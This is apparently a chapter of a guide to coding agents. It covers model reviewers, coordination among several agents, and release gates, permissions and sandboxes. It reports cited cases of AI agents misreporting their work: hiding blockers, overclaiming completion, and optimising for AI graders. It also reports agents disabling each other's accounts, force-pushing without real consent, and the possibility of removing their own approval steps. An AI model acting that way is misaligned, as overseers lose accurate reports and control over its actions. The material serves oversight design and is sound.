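In the libuv case, the assertion wrongly rejected the highest valid Unicode character, which the surrounding code handled correctly, and the developers fixed the bug by changing the assertion. An agent would need permission to edit assertions to make that repair, but it could then make any assertion failure disappear, so a person still has to decide whether the assertion or the code is wrong.

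## Checking work with another model

Tests can't check everything the shop wants from its discount codes. A test can confirm that an expired code gives no discount, but not that a customer will understand the message on the page or that the agent understood the request. A person could judge these things, and so could a model reviewer, which is a language model that reads or tries out the work, usually in a separate session from the agent that produced it. Sumner used two model reviewers, alongside the tests, on every change in the Bun port.

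### Why an agent's own verdict is weak evidence

The easiest reviewer to set up is the agent itself, which already has the code and the request in its context. But Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person can see that it's mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can measure quality, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with verifiable results.

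The research group Epoch AI found a similar bias when it gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better work by people, and that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

An agent can also mistake its own error for a real result. In a pilot experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", reports a test in which agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement produced by a training method from a human-written paper.

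Sometimes the agent's report leaves the problem out altogether. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) calls this "blocker deception". It reports that in two tests the new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. If the shop's agent couldn't reach the payment company's test service and didn't mention it, a reviewer that saw only the agent's report would have no reason to look for the problem. It's safer to give the reviewer the original request, the code and the log of tool calls.

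A separate session probably helps because the agent's context contains the assumptions that led to its mistakes. If it assumed that customers can combine two codes, it will still assume so when it rereads its work. Anthropic warns that separation doesn't remove the leniency by itself, because the reviewer is also a model and tends to judge other models' work generously. But developers find it much easier to make a separate reviewer sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own output.

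### Do models favour their own work?

A fresh session of the same model might still favour code that resembles its own. Researchers call this self-preference. It is hard to measure because a model may rate its own answers highly when they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the score a model gives its own answer with a trusted "gold" judgement of that answer. If the model gives its answer 9 out of 10 and the gold judgement is 7, the bias is 2 points.

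*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) identifies another problem with measuring self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to favor its own answers. The questions a model gets wrong are often ones it finds hard, and it may be poor at judging any answer to them. The study replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model and checked whether the judge preferred that one just as often. In reproductions of four well-known studies, the judge's uncertainty on hard questions explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant, although some evidence of bias remained.

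*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models for bias toward their own output. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the study found that greater capability didn't reduce this bias and could make it worse.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the shop's reviewer favours its own style, a model from another company should help. If the reviewer can't work out how discounts and sales tax interact, another model may struggle too, and a worked example from the owner would be more useful.

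### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's March 2026 article describes the best-known design built around a separate reviewer. The design was first used for web pages. One agent generated a page, and another opened it in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique for the next round. The scores covered design quality, originality, craft and functionality, with more weight on the first two because Claude already did well on the others. The evaluator's prompt included examples with detailed scores to bring its scoring closer to the author's preferences.

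Each page went through 5 to 15 rounds, which took up to four hours. Scores generally rose, but the author sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first versions, made before any feedback, were better than pages made without the criteria. The phrase "museum quality" in the criteria also made the designs look more alike.

The version for complete applications used three agents, all running Claude Opus 4.5.

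1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Its prompt tells it to be ambitious but to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would spread to everything built on it.
2. The generator takes one feature for the next stage of work, called a sprint. It proposes what to build and how to verify it.
3. The evaluator reviews the proposal. The two agents exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract".
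4. The generator builds the feature, assesses its own work and hands it over.
5. The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would, and also tests the server and the database.
6. It scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a detailed list of faults.

The separate thresholds mean that an attractive page can't make up for a broken checkout. Agreeing on the contract first also stops the generator from deciding afterwards that whatever it built was what it had meant to build. The contracts could be very detailed: one sprint, which covered the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. A short one for the shop might look like this:

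```
- SAVE10 takes 10% off the whole basket.
- An order can use only one discount code.
- An expired code leaves the total unchanged,
  and the page explains why.
- The discount is still there after a reload.
```

Like the tests an agent writes for its own code, the contract is only as good as the agents' understanding of the request.

The evaluator performed badly at first. It found real problems, then dismissed them as not serious and approved the work. It tested only the obvious paths through the application. The author read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong, changed the prompt to address them and ran it again. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, but the evaluator still missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features.

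### The game-maker comparison

To compare the design with a single agent, the author gave both the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro 2D games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its game didn't work because the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to input. The other system's planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the author could play the resulting game. It still had faults, including a wall that blocked the way and was too high to jump over. The system's version cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's.

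This is a case study whose author both designed the system and judged the results. It also does not isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the three-agent system had a much longer specification and a far larger budget as well. The same money would have paid for at least 20 attempts by the single agent, one of which might have produced a working game.

When Anthropic removed the sprints for Claude Opus 4.6, it moved the evaluation to the end of the run. A music production program built this way took about four hours and $124 in tokens. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. It was less useful for judging the music itself, because Claude can't hear.

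With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was worth its cost only on the hardest parts of a build. A team can test whether its tasks are hard enough to justify the evaluator by running it on a sample of finished work and counting the real faults it finds.

### Models as code reviewers

Anthropic's untuned evaluator was too lenient, but a model reviewer can also be too harsh. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python functions with descriptions of what each should do, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models couldn't run anything. The researchers used more than 700 tasks from three public benchmarks and paired each task's correct solution with a buggy one, so they could count both how often the models rejected correct code and how often they accepted buggy code.

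The first of three prompts asked the model only for a yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation, and the third asked the model to explain any "no" and then fix the code.

Jin and Chen found that models often rejected correct code and also accepted buggy code. Asking for explanations and fixes led to more misjudgements, even though developers often add such requests to encourage careful thought. Jin and Chen suggest that these prompts push a model towards finding fault, so it reports errors that don't exist. In a coding loop, an agent could then rewrite a function that already works.

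The study included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which were old by December 2026, and the functions it used are much smaller than a typical pull request. Newer models may well do better. Still, the result qualifies Anthropic's advice to make evaluators sceptical, because a prompt that makes a reviewer reject more bad code may also make it reject more good code. Anyone tuning a reviewer should test it on code they know is right as well as code they know is wrong.

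A single average can hide a judge's mistakes because wrong approvals and wrong rejections can cancel out. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) calculates a "bias coefficient" for each judge, which is the share of programs the judge approves minus the share that pass their tests. If five of ten programs pass and the judge approves only the other five, its coefficient is zero, indicating no overall leaning, even though all ten verdicts are wrong.

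As a remedy, Jin and Chen propose running the reviewer's fix. If the shop's reviewer reports that a discount calculation rounds incorrectly, the harness can ask for corrected code and run the same tests on both versions. If the original passes and the correction fails, the complaint was probably mistaken, while the opposite result means the reviewer has found a real bug. This works only for complaints that a test can settle, so it won't help with a confusing message on the checkout page.

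### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding a second reviewer to an unreliable one helps little if both tend to accept the same wrong changes. If each accepts half of all wrong changes and their mistakes are independent, only a quarter will get past both. But if the second accepts nine in ten of the wrong changes that got past the first, 45% will get past both, hardly fewer than the 50% that get past one reviewer alone.

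The second reviewer also rejects some good work. Suppose that 70 of 100 changes are correct and each reviewer independently rejects a tenth of those. A change goes ahead only if every reviewer accepts it.

| Reviewers | Right changes accepted | Wrong changes accepted | Accepted changes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| One | 63 | 15 | 81% |
| Two, independent | 56.7 | 7.5 | 88% |
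| Two, with shared blind spots | 56.7 | 13.5 | 81% |

In the last row, the second reviewer rejects a tenth of the right changes that reach it and a tenth of the wrong ones. The share of accepted changes that are right is therefore the same as with one reviewer, but the team has lost six right changes and paid for another review.

Testing the second reviewer alone would not reveal this, because it still catches half of all wrong changes. The useful figure is the share of the first reviewer's misses that it catches. A team can estimate that share by planting bugs and looking only at those the first reviewer missed.

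Models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

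After controlling for factors such as accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Choosing a reviewer from another company would therefore remove only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies, so two of the best models may be less diverse than they seem.

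Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A weak reviewer could similarly reject good code from a stronger agent.

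These percentages come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't carry over directly to code review, where a model has to find bugs. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern when models graded work against written criteria. It compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster judges. Even at high effort settings, the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one decision model, Jev. More expensive models from the same vendors also shared Jev's errors.

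The study couldn't determine the cause. The judges may have had similar training, or they may all have read the criteria too literally. The criteria may also have relied on unwritten conventions, in which case clearer criteria would help more than a third judge.

Reviewers are more likely to catch different mistakes if they get different evidence. One could read the code while another uses the running application, as Anthropic's evaluator did. The first might notice that a discount calculation ignores refunds, while the second would discover that the "Apply" button does nothing. Telling one copy of a model to be a security expert and another to be a tester changes what they look for, but both may still have the same gaps in their knowledge.

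### Agent review and human review

OpenAI's million-line project went furthest in handing review to agents. Lopopolo says that Codex first reviews its own change, then requests reviews from other agents and revises until they all approve. People may review pull requests but don't have to; they set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the results. When a person spots a problem in review, the team turns the comment into documentation or a linter rule so the correction applies to later changes too.

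The argument for this is mainly about time. The project grew by about 670 lines per pull request, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. An engineer who carefully read 400 lines an hour would need nearly six hours a day to review their own agents' output. Lopopolo says that in such a project "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but that the same approach would be irresponsible in a team that produced changes slowly.

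How easily mistakes can be corrected depends on the product as much as on the pace of work. OpenAI's product was an internal beta with some outside testers. If the shop charges a thousand customers the wrong price, fixing the code takes minutes, but the shop must also find and refund those customers, and some may not come back.

Revising until every reviewer approves carries the same risk as retrying until the tests pass, because a wrong change may eventually get through. An agent may also learn what its reviewer approves, and a reviewer that returns detailed criticism every time gives it plenty of information about how to get that approval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted, though this is one commentator's impression.

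A person who knows the business can catch mistakes that even repeated agent review would miss, such as a discount that breaks the shop's agreement with a supplier. A person also probably shares fewer of a model's mistakes than another model does, though Kim and colleagues' leaderboard comparison covered only models. But someone with 25 pull requests to review each day may start approving them without reading them, and Tech Times warns that human oversight can become a rubber stamp.

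The shop could therefore let agents review every change and have its owner read only a few things. Changes to prices, refunds and customer data are worth reading in full. The list of completion criteria is also worth reading in full before the agent starts, because it is much shorter than the code and is the easiest place for the owner to notice that the agent has misunderstood the request.

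## Coordinating several agents

So far one agent has written all of the shop's code, and other models have only reviewed it. The new website needs customer accounts, product search, discount codes and gift cards, and the developer could give each job to a different agent. Orchestrating several agents can finish a large project sooner, but it also produces failures that would not happen with one agent working alone.

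### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who holds the plan | How results come together | If one agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead agent with subagents | The lead | The lead reads each subagent's report and combines them | The lead can assign the job again, but if the lead fails, the work stops until it resumes |
| Parallel workers in separate copies of the code | A planning agent or a shared task list | Each worker merges its commits into the main version | The others carry on, and the task waits for a new worker |
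| A fixed pipeline of roles | The program that runs the pipeline | Each agent passes its output to the next | Later agents wait, or build on a bad result |
| A layer above several vendors' harnesses | The layer, or the person running it | Usually through a shared repository and outside checks | The layer can try the task in another harness |

Real systems often mix these. Since February 2026, for example, Claude Code has let a lead agent delegate to teammates that work in parallel (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*). MetaGPT is a pipeline whose agents play a product manager, an architect and an engineer. Omnigent, from Databricks, directs eleven vendors' harnesses through one interface, and Barbaste and colleagues found that it has no code-editing loop of its own.

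A lead agent can treat a subagent much like any other tool, sending it a request and getting back a report. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that agents work together efficiently this way but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an extreme case from the same research. Three Claude agents received incompatible instructions for one software project, and none knew about the others. They took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and eventually disabled each other's accounts.

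### Two correct changes that break each other

Agents can also do damage without disagreeing. Suppose agent A adds discount codes to the shop while agent B adds refunds in a separate copy of the code.

```
# Agent A, in pricing.py (prices in cents)
def amount_due(price, code):
    if code == "SAVE10":
        return price * 90 // 100
    return price

# Agent B, in refunds.py
def refund_due(price):
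    return price
```

Agent A's test checks that a $20 item costs $18 with the discount code. Agent B's test checks that returning a $20 item refunds $20, which is right in agent B's copy because discounts don't exist there. Both tests pass. The two agents edited different files, so Git, which manages the repository, merges their work without reporting a conflict.

A customer can now buy the item for $18, return it and receive $20. Running every test again on the merged program wouldn't reveal this, because both tests still pass. It takes a test that covers the two features together:

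```
paid = amount_due(2000, "SAVE10")
assert refund_due(2000) <= paid
```

Neither agent had a reason to write this test, because neither knew about the other's feature. Whoever has the overall plan has to provide the test, preferably before the agents start work.

The conflicts that Git does detect are often harmless. In Bernstein's *Ten agents, one release*, an account of parallel agents working on a small project, two agents had each added a command to the same list. Git couldn't combine the edits, but keeping both resolved the conflict in less than two minutes. The same thing happened with two more pull requests, and Bernstein suggests splitting the list into separate files.

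### Cursor's browser project

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, ran some of the largest published experiments with coding agents in early 2026. The main project was a web browser written from scratch. Wilson Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains that a single agent failed quickly, losing track of its work and often declaring success far too early. Cursor then tried four kinds of team:

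1. Agents of equal rank chose their own tasks through a shared file, and had to lock the file before changing it. They held locks too long or forgot to release them. Without locks, they were still confused about who was doing what.
2. A planner wrote a plan, an executor carried it out with the help of workers, and a judge decided whether to go round again. This fixed many of the problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt to new discoveries.
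3. The executor took over the planning too. It now had so many duties that it stopped running workers at random, did their work itself and claimed to be finished when it wasn't.
4. Planners divided the goal into tasks, handing large areas to planners of their own, and wrote no code. Each worker did one task in its own copy of the repository and sent back a report that included concerns and surprises.

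Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, adds that under the first design, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. They also avoided difficult jobs and made small, safe changes instead, because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

The fourth design ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. At its peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once, according to Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. Cursor had started with an extra agent that checked and merged the other agents' work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

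Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because one typo could halt the project as many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. The team accepted a small, steady number of errors and proposed a separate release branch, where an agent would regularly take a snapshot of the code and clean it up. For a shop that takes payments, the main version of the code may never be fit to release without that cleanup.

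Cursor later admitted that the browser was far from polished. Lin attributes some of its faults to the instructions, because a team this large carries out a vague request at enormous scale.

### Fewer commits, better software

By July, Cursor had rebuilt the system to deal with specific coordination failures, which Wilson Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*.

| Failure | Cursor's remedy |
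|---|---|
| Two planners solve the same problem in different ways | No two areas of work may decide the same design question |
| Planners keep reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and the compiler checks the code's links to them |
| Workers overwrite each other's edits or abandon their own | A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts |
| Popular files grow until every change to them collides | Workers flag the file, and another agent splits it while new commits wait |
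| Agents won't touch core code that needs to change | An agent may break it on purpose, with a comment that tells the others why |

Cursor compared the old and new systems by having each rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time budget. The agents had no internet access and weren't told about the test suite that would grade them.

With the model Grok 4.5, the old system worked about 70 times as fast as the new one and made 68,000 commits within two hours, but most of them were wasted effort. It had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, while the new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents edited the most contested file, and three separate packages handled SQL, the database query language.

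After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every run of the new system later reached 100%. With one pair of models, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

Cursor reported these results itself, apparently from one run per combination. It made its changes together, so the gain from each is unknown. The results still show that counting commits is a poor way to judge a team of agents.

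### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

By September 2026, Anthropic had used dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains that early attempts failed because agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work. The Prove2Me platform, which solved these problems, keeps a graph of every statement still to be proved.

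*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt without that platform or the researcher. One lead and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They used about a third as many output tokens as the first attempt, and their proof was a seventh as long.

Each agent had its own sandbox and repository branch. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in an ordinary database, which can handle a thousand agents writing at once. In earlier tests, all the agents shared one machine, and more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processor time ran out.

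Anthropic helped the team by supplying a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the route and 47 smaller results from the September proof. The model was also newer, so the speed can't be attributed entirely to the extra agents.

Proofs also suit this kind of teamwork unusually well. An agent that uses another's theorem needs to know only the theorem's statement, and the proof language Lean rejects any proof that doesn't establish it. Agent B's refund function had no such statement, and its test specified the refund for a $20 item but not what the customer had paid.

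### Diffusion of responsibility

People are sometimes less likely to help in an emergency when they are in a group than when they are alone, because each expects someone else to act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also happens among AI agents.

Their main task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose which goal to give up. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and even a perfect program would have to treat 27 to reach 95%, at an average cost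 of $1,445 per patient.

In another task, they built a program to recommend 50 news articles that would get many views but include few false stories. The most popular articles were mostly false, so these goals conflicted too.

The researchers gave each task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and the coders couldn't message each other. The researchers repeated this with five Claude models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

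Teams were generally less safe than single agents. On the sepsis task, a team running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught 59 percentage points less of the cases than a single agent did, so it missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 or less for the two weaker models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's ability or from how it performs alone.

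Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the transcripts for evidence of what went wrong. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Because each agent kept to its assigned part, which is normally good behaviour, none took responsibility for the whole program.

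On the sepsis task, these differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted statistically for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which could be chance. The researchers observed these behaviours instead of assigning them at random, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

### Which remedies worked

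The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the plain team's average safety score. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't false.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
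| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the complete program, and it could change any file. The document stated the program's safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing the work. Each measure helped in some cases, but only the two together were dependable, and even they closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

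Safety leads and the document probably work in different ways. The leads made the team more likely to test the whole program and repair it. The document didn't increase testing, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious with their own parts.

Group chat had inconsistent effects. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Review didn't reliably help either, whether the coders reviewed each other, the manager reviewed everyone or each coder had a dedicated reviewer. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system made little difference. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety also had little effect, perhaps because each could leave it to the others.

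The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with ethically dubious requests. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones than it did. The differences were smaller with other models.

All five models were Anthropic's. The two goals in each programming task were designed to conflict, so a higher safety score usually meant a worse result on cost or views, and someone who cared more about cost or views could reasonably prefer the team's choice. The shop could still apply the findings by stating in its plan that no customer may get back more than they paid, and by giving one agent the job of testing the whole checkout and permission to fix any part of it.

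### Shared mistakes and long chains of command

Giving the same job to three agents is less of a safeguard if they tend to fail on the same tasks. When each agent fails one time in ten, all three will fail together once in a thousand attempts if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail on the same tasks. Pan and colleagues point to recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

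This matters most when agents are meant to back each other up. When each agent does a different part of a project and all of them must succeed, shared failures can help, as with the errors in a long task. Three agents that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed 73% of the time if their failures were independent, and up to 90% of the time if they tended to fail together.

The same review reports that in some centrally run hierarchies, agents broke authorisation rules more often as chains of delegation grew longer, even when the longer chains completed more tasks. One plausible reason is that agents shorten the instructions at each handover. The shop's owner might tell the lead not to email customers, and the lead might leave this out when it asks a subagent to test the order confirmations. If that subagent delegates again, the last agent has no way to know about the rule. A harness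 that blocks outgoing email for every agent enforces the rule even when an agent fails to pass it on.

### What coordination costs

If every agent can message every other, a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that may need to talk, which is 36 pairs for nine agents and 499,500 for a thousand. If one agent leads and the others message only the lead, nine agents need eight links and a thousand need 999, but the lead has to read all the messages.

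The choice of model for each role can affect cost even more. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists the costs of the four SQLite runs, all of which eventually passed every test.

| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

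Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so using a cheap worker model saves a lot of money. Workers cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the cheapest run. A planner's cost also depends on how many tokens it uses. Fable 5's price per token was about twice that of Opus 4.8, but it cost slightly less as a planner because it used fewer tokens. However, its workers then needed several times as many tokens to carry out the plan.

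Checking can use many tokens too. *Tokenomics* (2026) found that code review used 59.4% of the tokens in one multi-agent system, but Lin considers review worthwhile because it uses far fewer resources than the work it checks. So the right share of tokens for review probably depends on how many rounds of review a system allows.

Anthropic's thousand agents used about two billion output tokens, judging by the six billion that Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports for the September proof. At $40 per million, the price given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), those tokens would cost about $80,000, excluding input tokens.

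### When one agent is better

Extra agents save time only on work that can happen in parallel. If four hours of a ten-hour job have to happen in order, even a thousand agents will need four hours, plus the time they spend coordinating.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic found that coordinated groups of agents discovered about as many software vulnerabilities per token as agents working separately. When the parts of a job are independent, separate agents that don't communicate may do as well as a team.

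One agent is the better choice when the task fits comfortably in one session, when its parts have undocumented dependencies on each other, or when no check covers the combined result. It's also the sensible starting point, because a developer can't tell whether a team of agents helps without knowing what one agent does with the same budget.

For the shop, a separate agent can build product search, since search only reads the catalogue. Discount codes, gift cards and refunds all affect how much a customer pays or gets back, so one agent should build all three.

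## Releasing an agent's changes: permissions, staged release and rollback

The shop's agent has built discount codes and refunds, and the tests pass, but no customer can use them yet. Before they can, the change has to get through several release gates, which are conditions that a change must meet to move to the next stage. The shop could arrange them like this:

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
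|---|---|---|
| Pull request | The agent proposes the change | The agent |
| Automated checks | The pipeline runs the tests and linters | The pipeline; the agent can't skip or edit the checks |
| Review | Model reviewers read everything, and the owner reads changes to prices, refunds and customer data | The owner, for those changes |
| Test environment | The new version runs on a copy of the shop with invented customers | The agent |
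| Release to 1% of traffic | A few real customers get the new version | The owner |
| Monitoring | The pipeline compares the new version with the old one | The pipeline |
| Full release | Everyone gets the new version | The owner, if the change affects money or data |
| Rollback | Everyone returns to the old version | The pipeline or the agent; the owner, if data must change too |

The agent never needs approval to stop a release or to take an action the shop can easily reverse. A person must approve any step that would expose more customers to the change or could destroy something. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, recommends a similar split, in which people authorise high-risk operations and written policies cover the rest.

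Goel points out that an agent in a tight sandbox may still be able to trigger a workflow that runs with production credentials. If the shop's agent can edit the file that defines the release steps, it can remove the step that requires the owner's approval in the same pull request that adds discount codes. The owner should therefore approve every change to that file, and the runner should receive the deployment token only after the owner has approved the release.

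### What rules, prompts and sandboxes restrict

While the agent is working, its harness can limit it in three ways.

| Control | What it decides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | Whether a type of action may run, needs approval or is forbidden | Whatever an allowed command can do |
| Approval prompt | Whether one particular action goes ahead | A person may approve it without reading |
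| Sandbox | Which files, networks and systems a program can reach | Anything inside the boundary |

Permission rules are easy to make too broad. A rule that allows `python`, for example, allows scripts that can delete files or send them to a stranger. Removing tools that the agent doesn't need also helps. In a small experiment by Goel, an agent based on GPT-5.1 went beyond the scope of a task in 40% of runs by using a shell when the task required only reading and writing files.

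Codex combines a sandbox with approvals. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default, and the agent can typically write only to its current workspace. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex works freely inside that boundary and asks before going beyond it. The shop's agent could therefore edit `checkout.py` without asking, but would have to ask before downloading a new library. The `untrusted` policy also requires approval for any command outside a trusted set. The `never` policy turns the prompts off, and combining it with full access removes the sandbox as well.

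A sandbox doesn't check the quality of the code inside it. Anthropic warns that an agent with write access to a project can still damage that project, and that any permitted network connection can be used to send out data the agent can read. One of Claude Code's isolation options leaves its file tools and MCP servers running directly on the developer's machine. Isolation can also fail outright, as METR showed in its August 2026 investigation of a July OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation.

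### Why people approve without reading

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users approve about 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. The high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve.

In an experiment described in the same article, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

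The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with a real database at stake may do better. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so they don't easily explain the decline. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was introducing an alternative to prompts.

Repetition probably makes people less careful when they review an agent's permission requests. After fifty harmless requests, reading the next one seems like a waste of time, especially when it interrupts other work. The prompt also shows the command, but the reviewer may not be able to tell much about the consequences from it. For example, `python cleanup.py` could delete temporary files or a shop's entire order history.

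Some people then turn off the prompts altogether. Resilient Cyber, summarising an Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

A better remedy is to ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about design rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. The shop's owner could get one question per release, with a summary such as "changes how checkout calculates prices, adds one column to the orders table, deletes nothing".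 The pipeline should produce the last two items from the actual database commands, because the agent's description could be wrong.

### Letting a model approve

A harness can also send risky actions to another model for approval. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

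1. Reading files and editing code inside the project go ahead without a check.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model reasons about the action more carefully and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness turns to a person.

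The approving model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't affect its decision. It also doesn't receive tool results, where an outsider's instructions would be most likely to appear. By default, it blocks pushing directly to the main branch, deploying to production, and rerunning a failed deployment with its checks turned off.

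Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. An earlier version missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted, and blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, which overwrites a branch's history.

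Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

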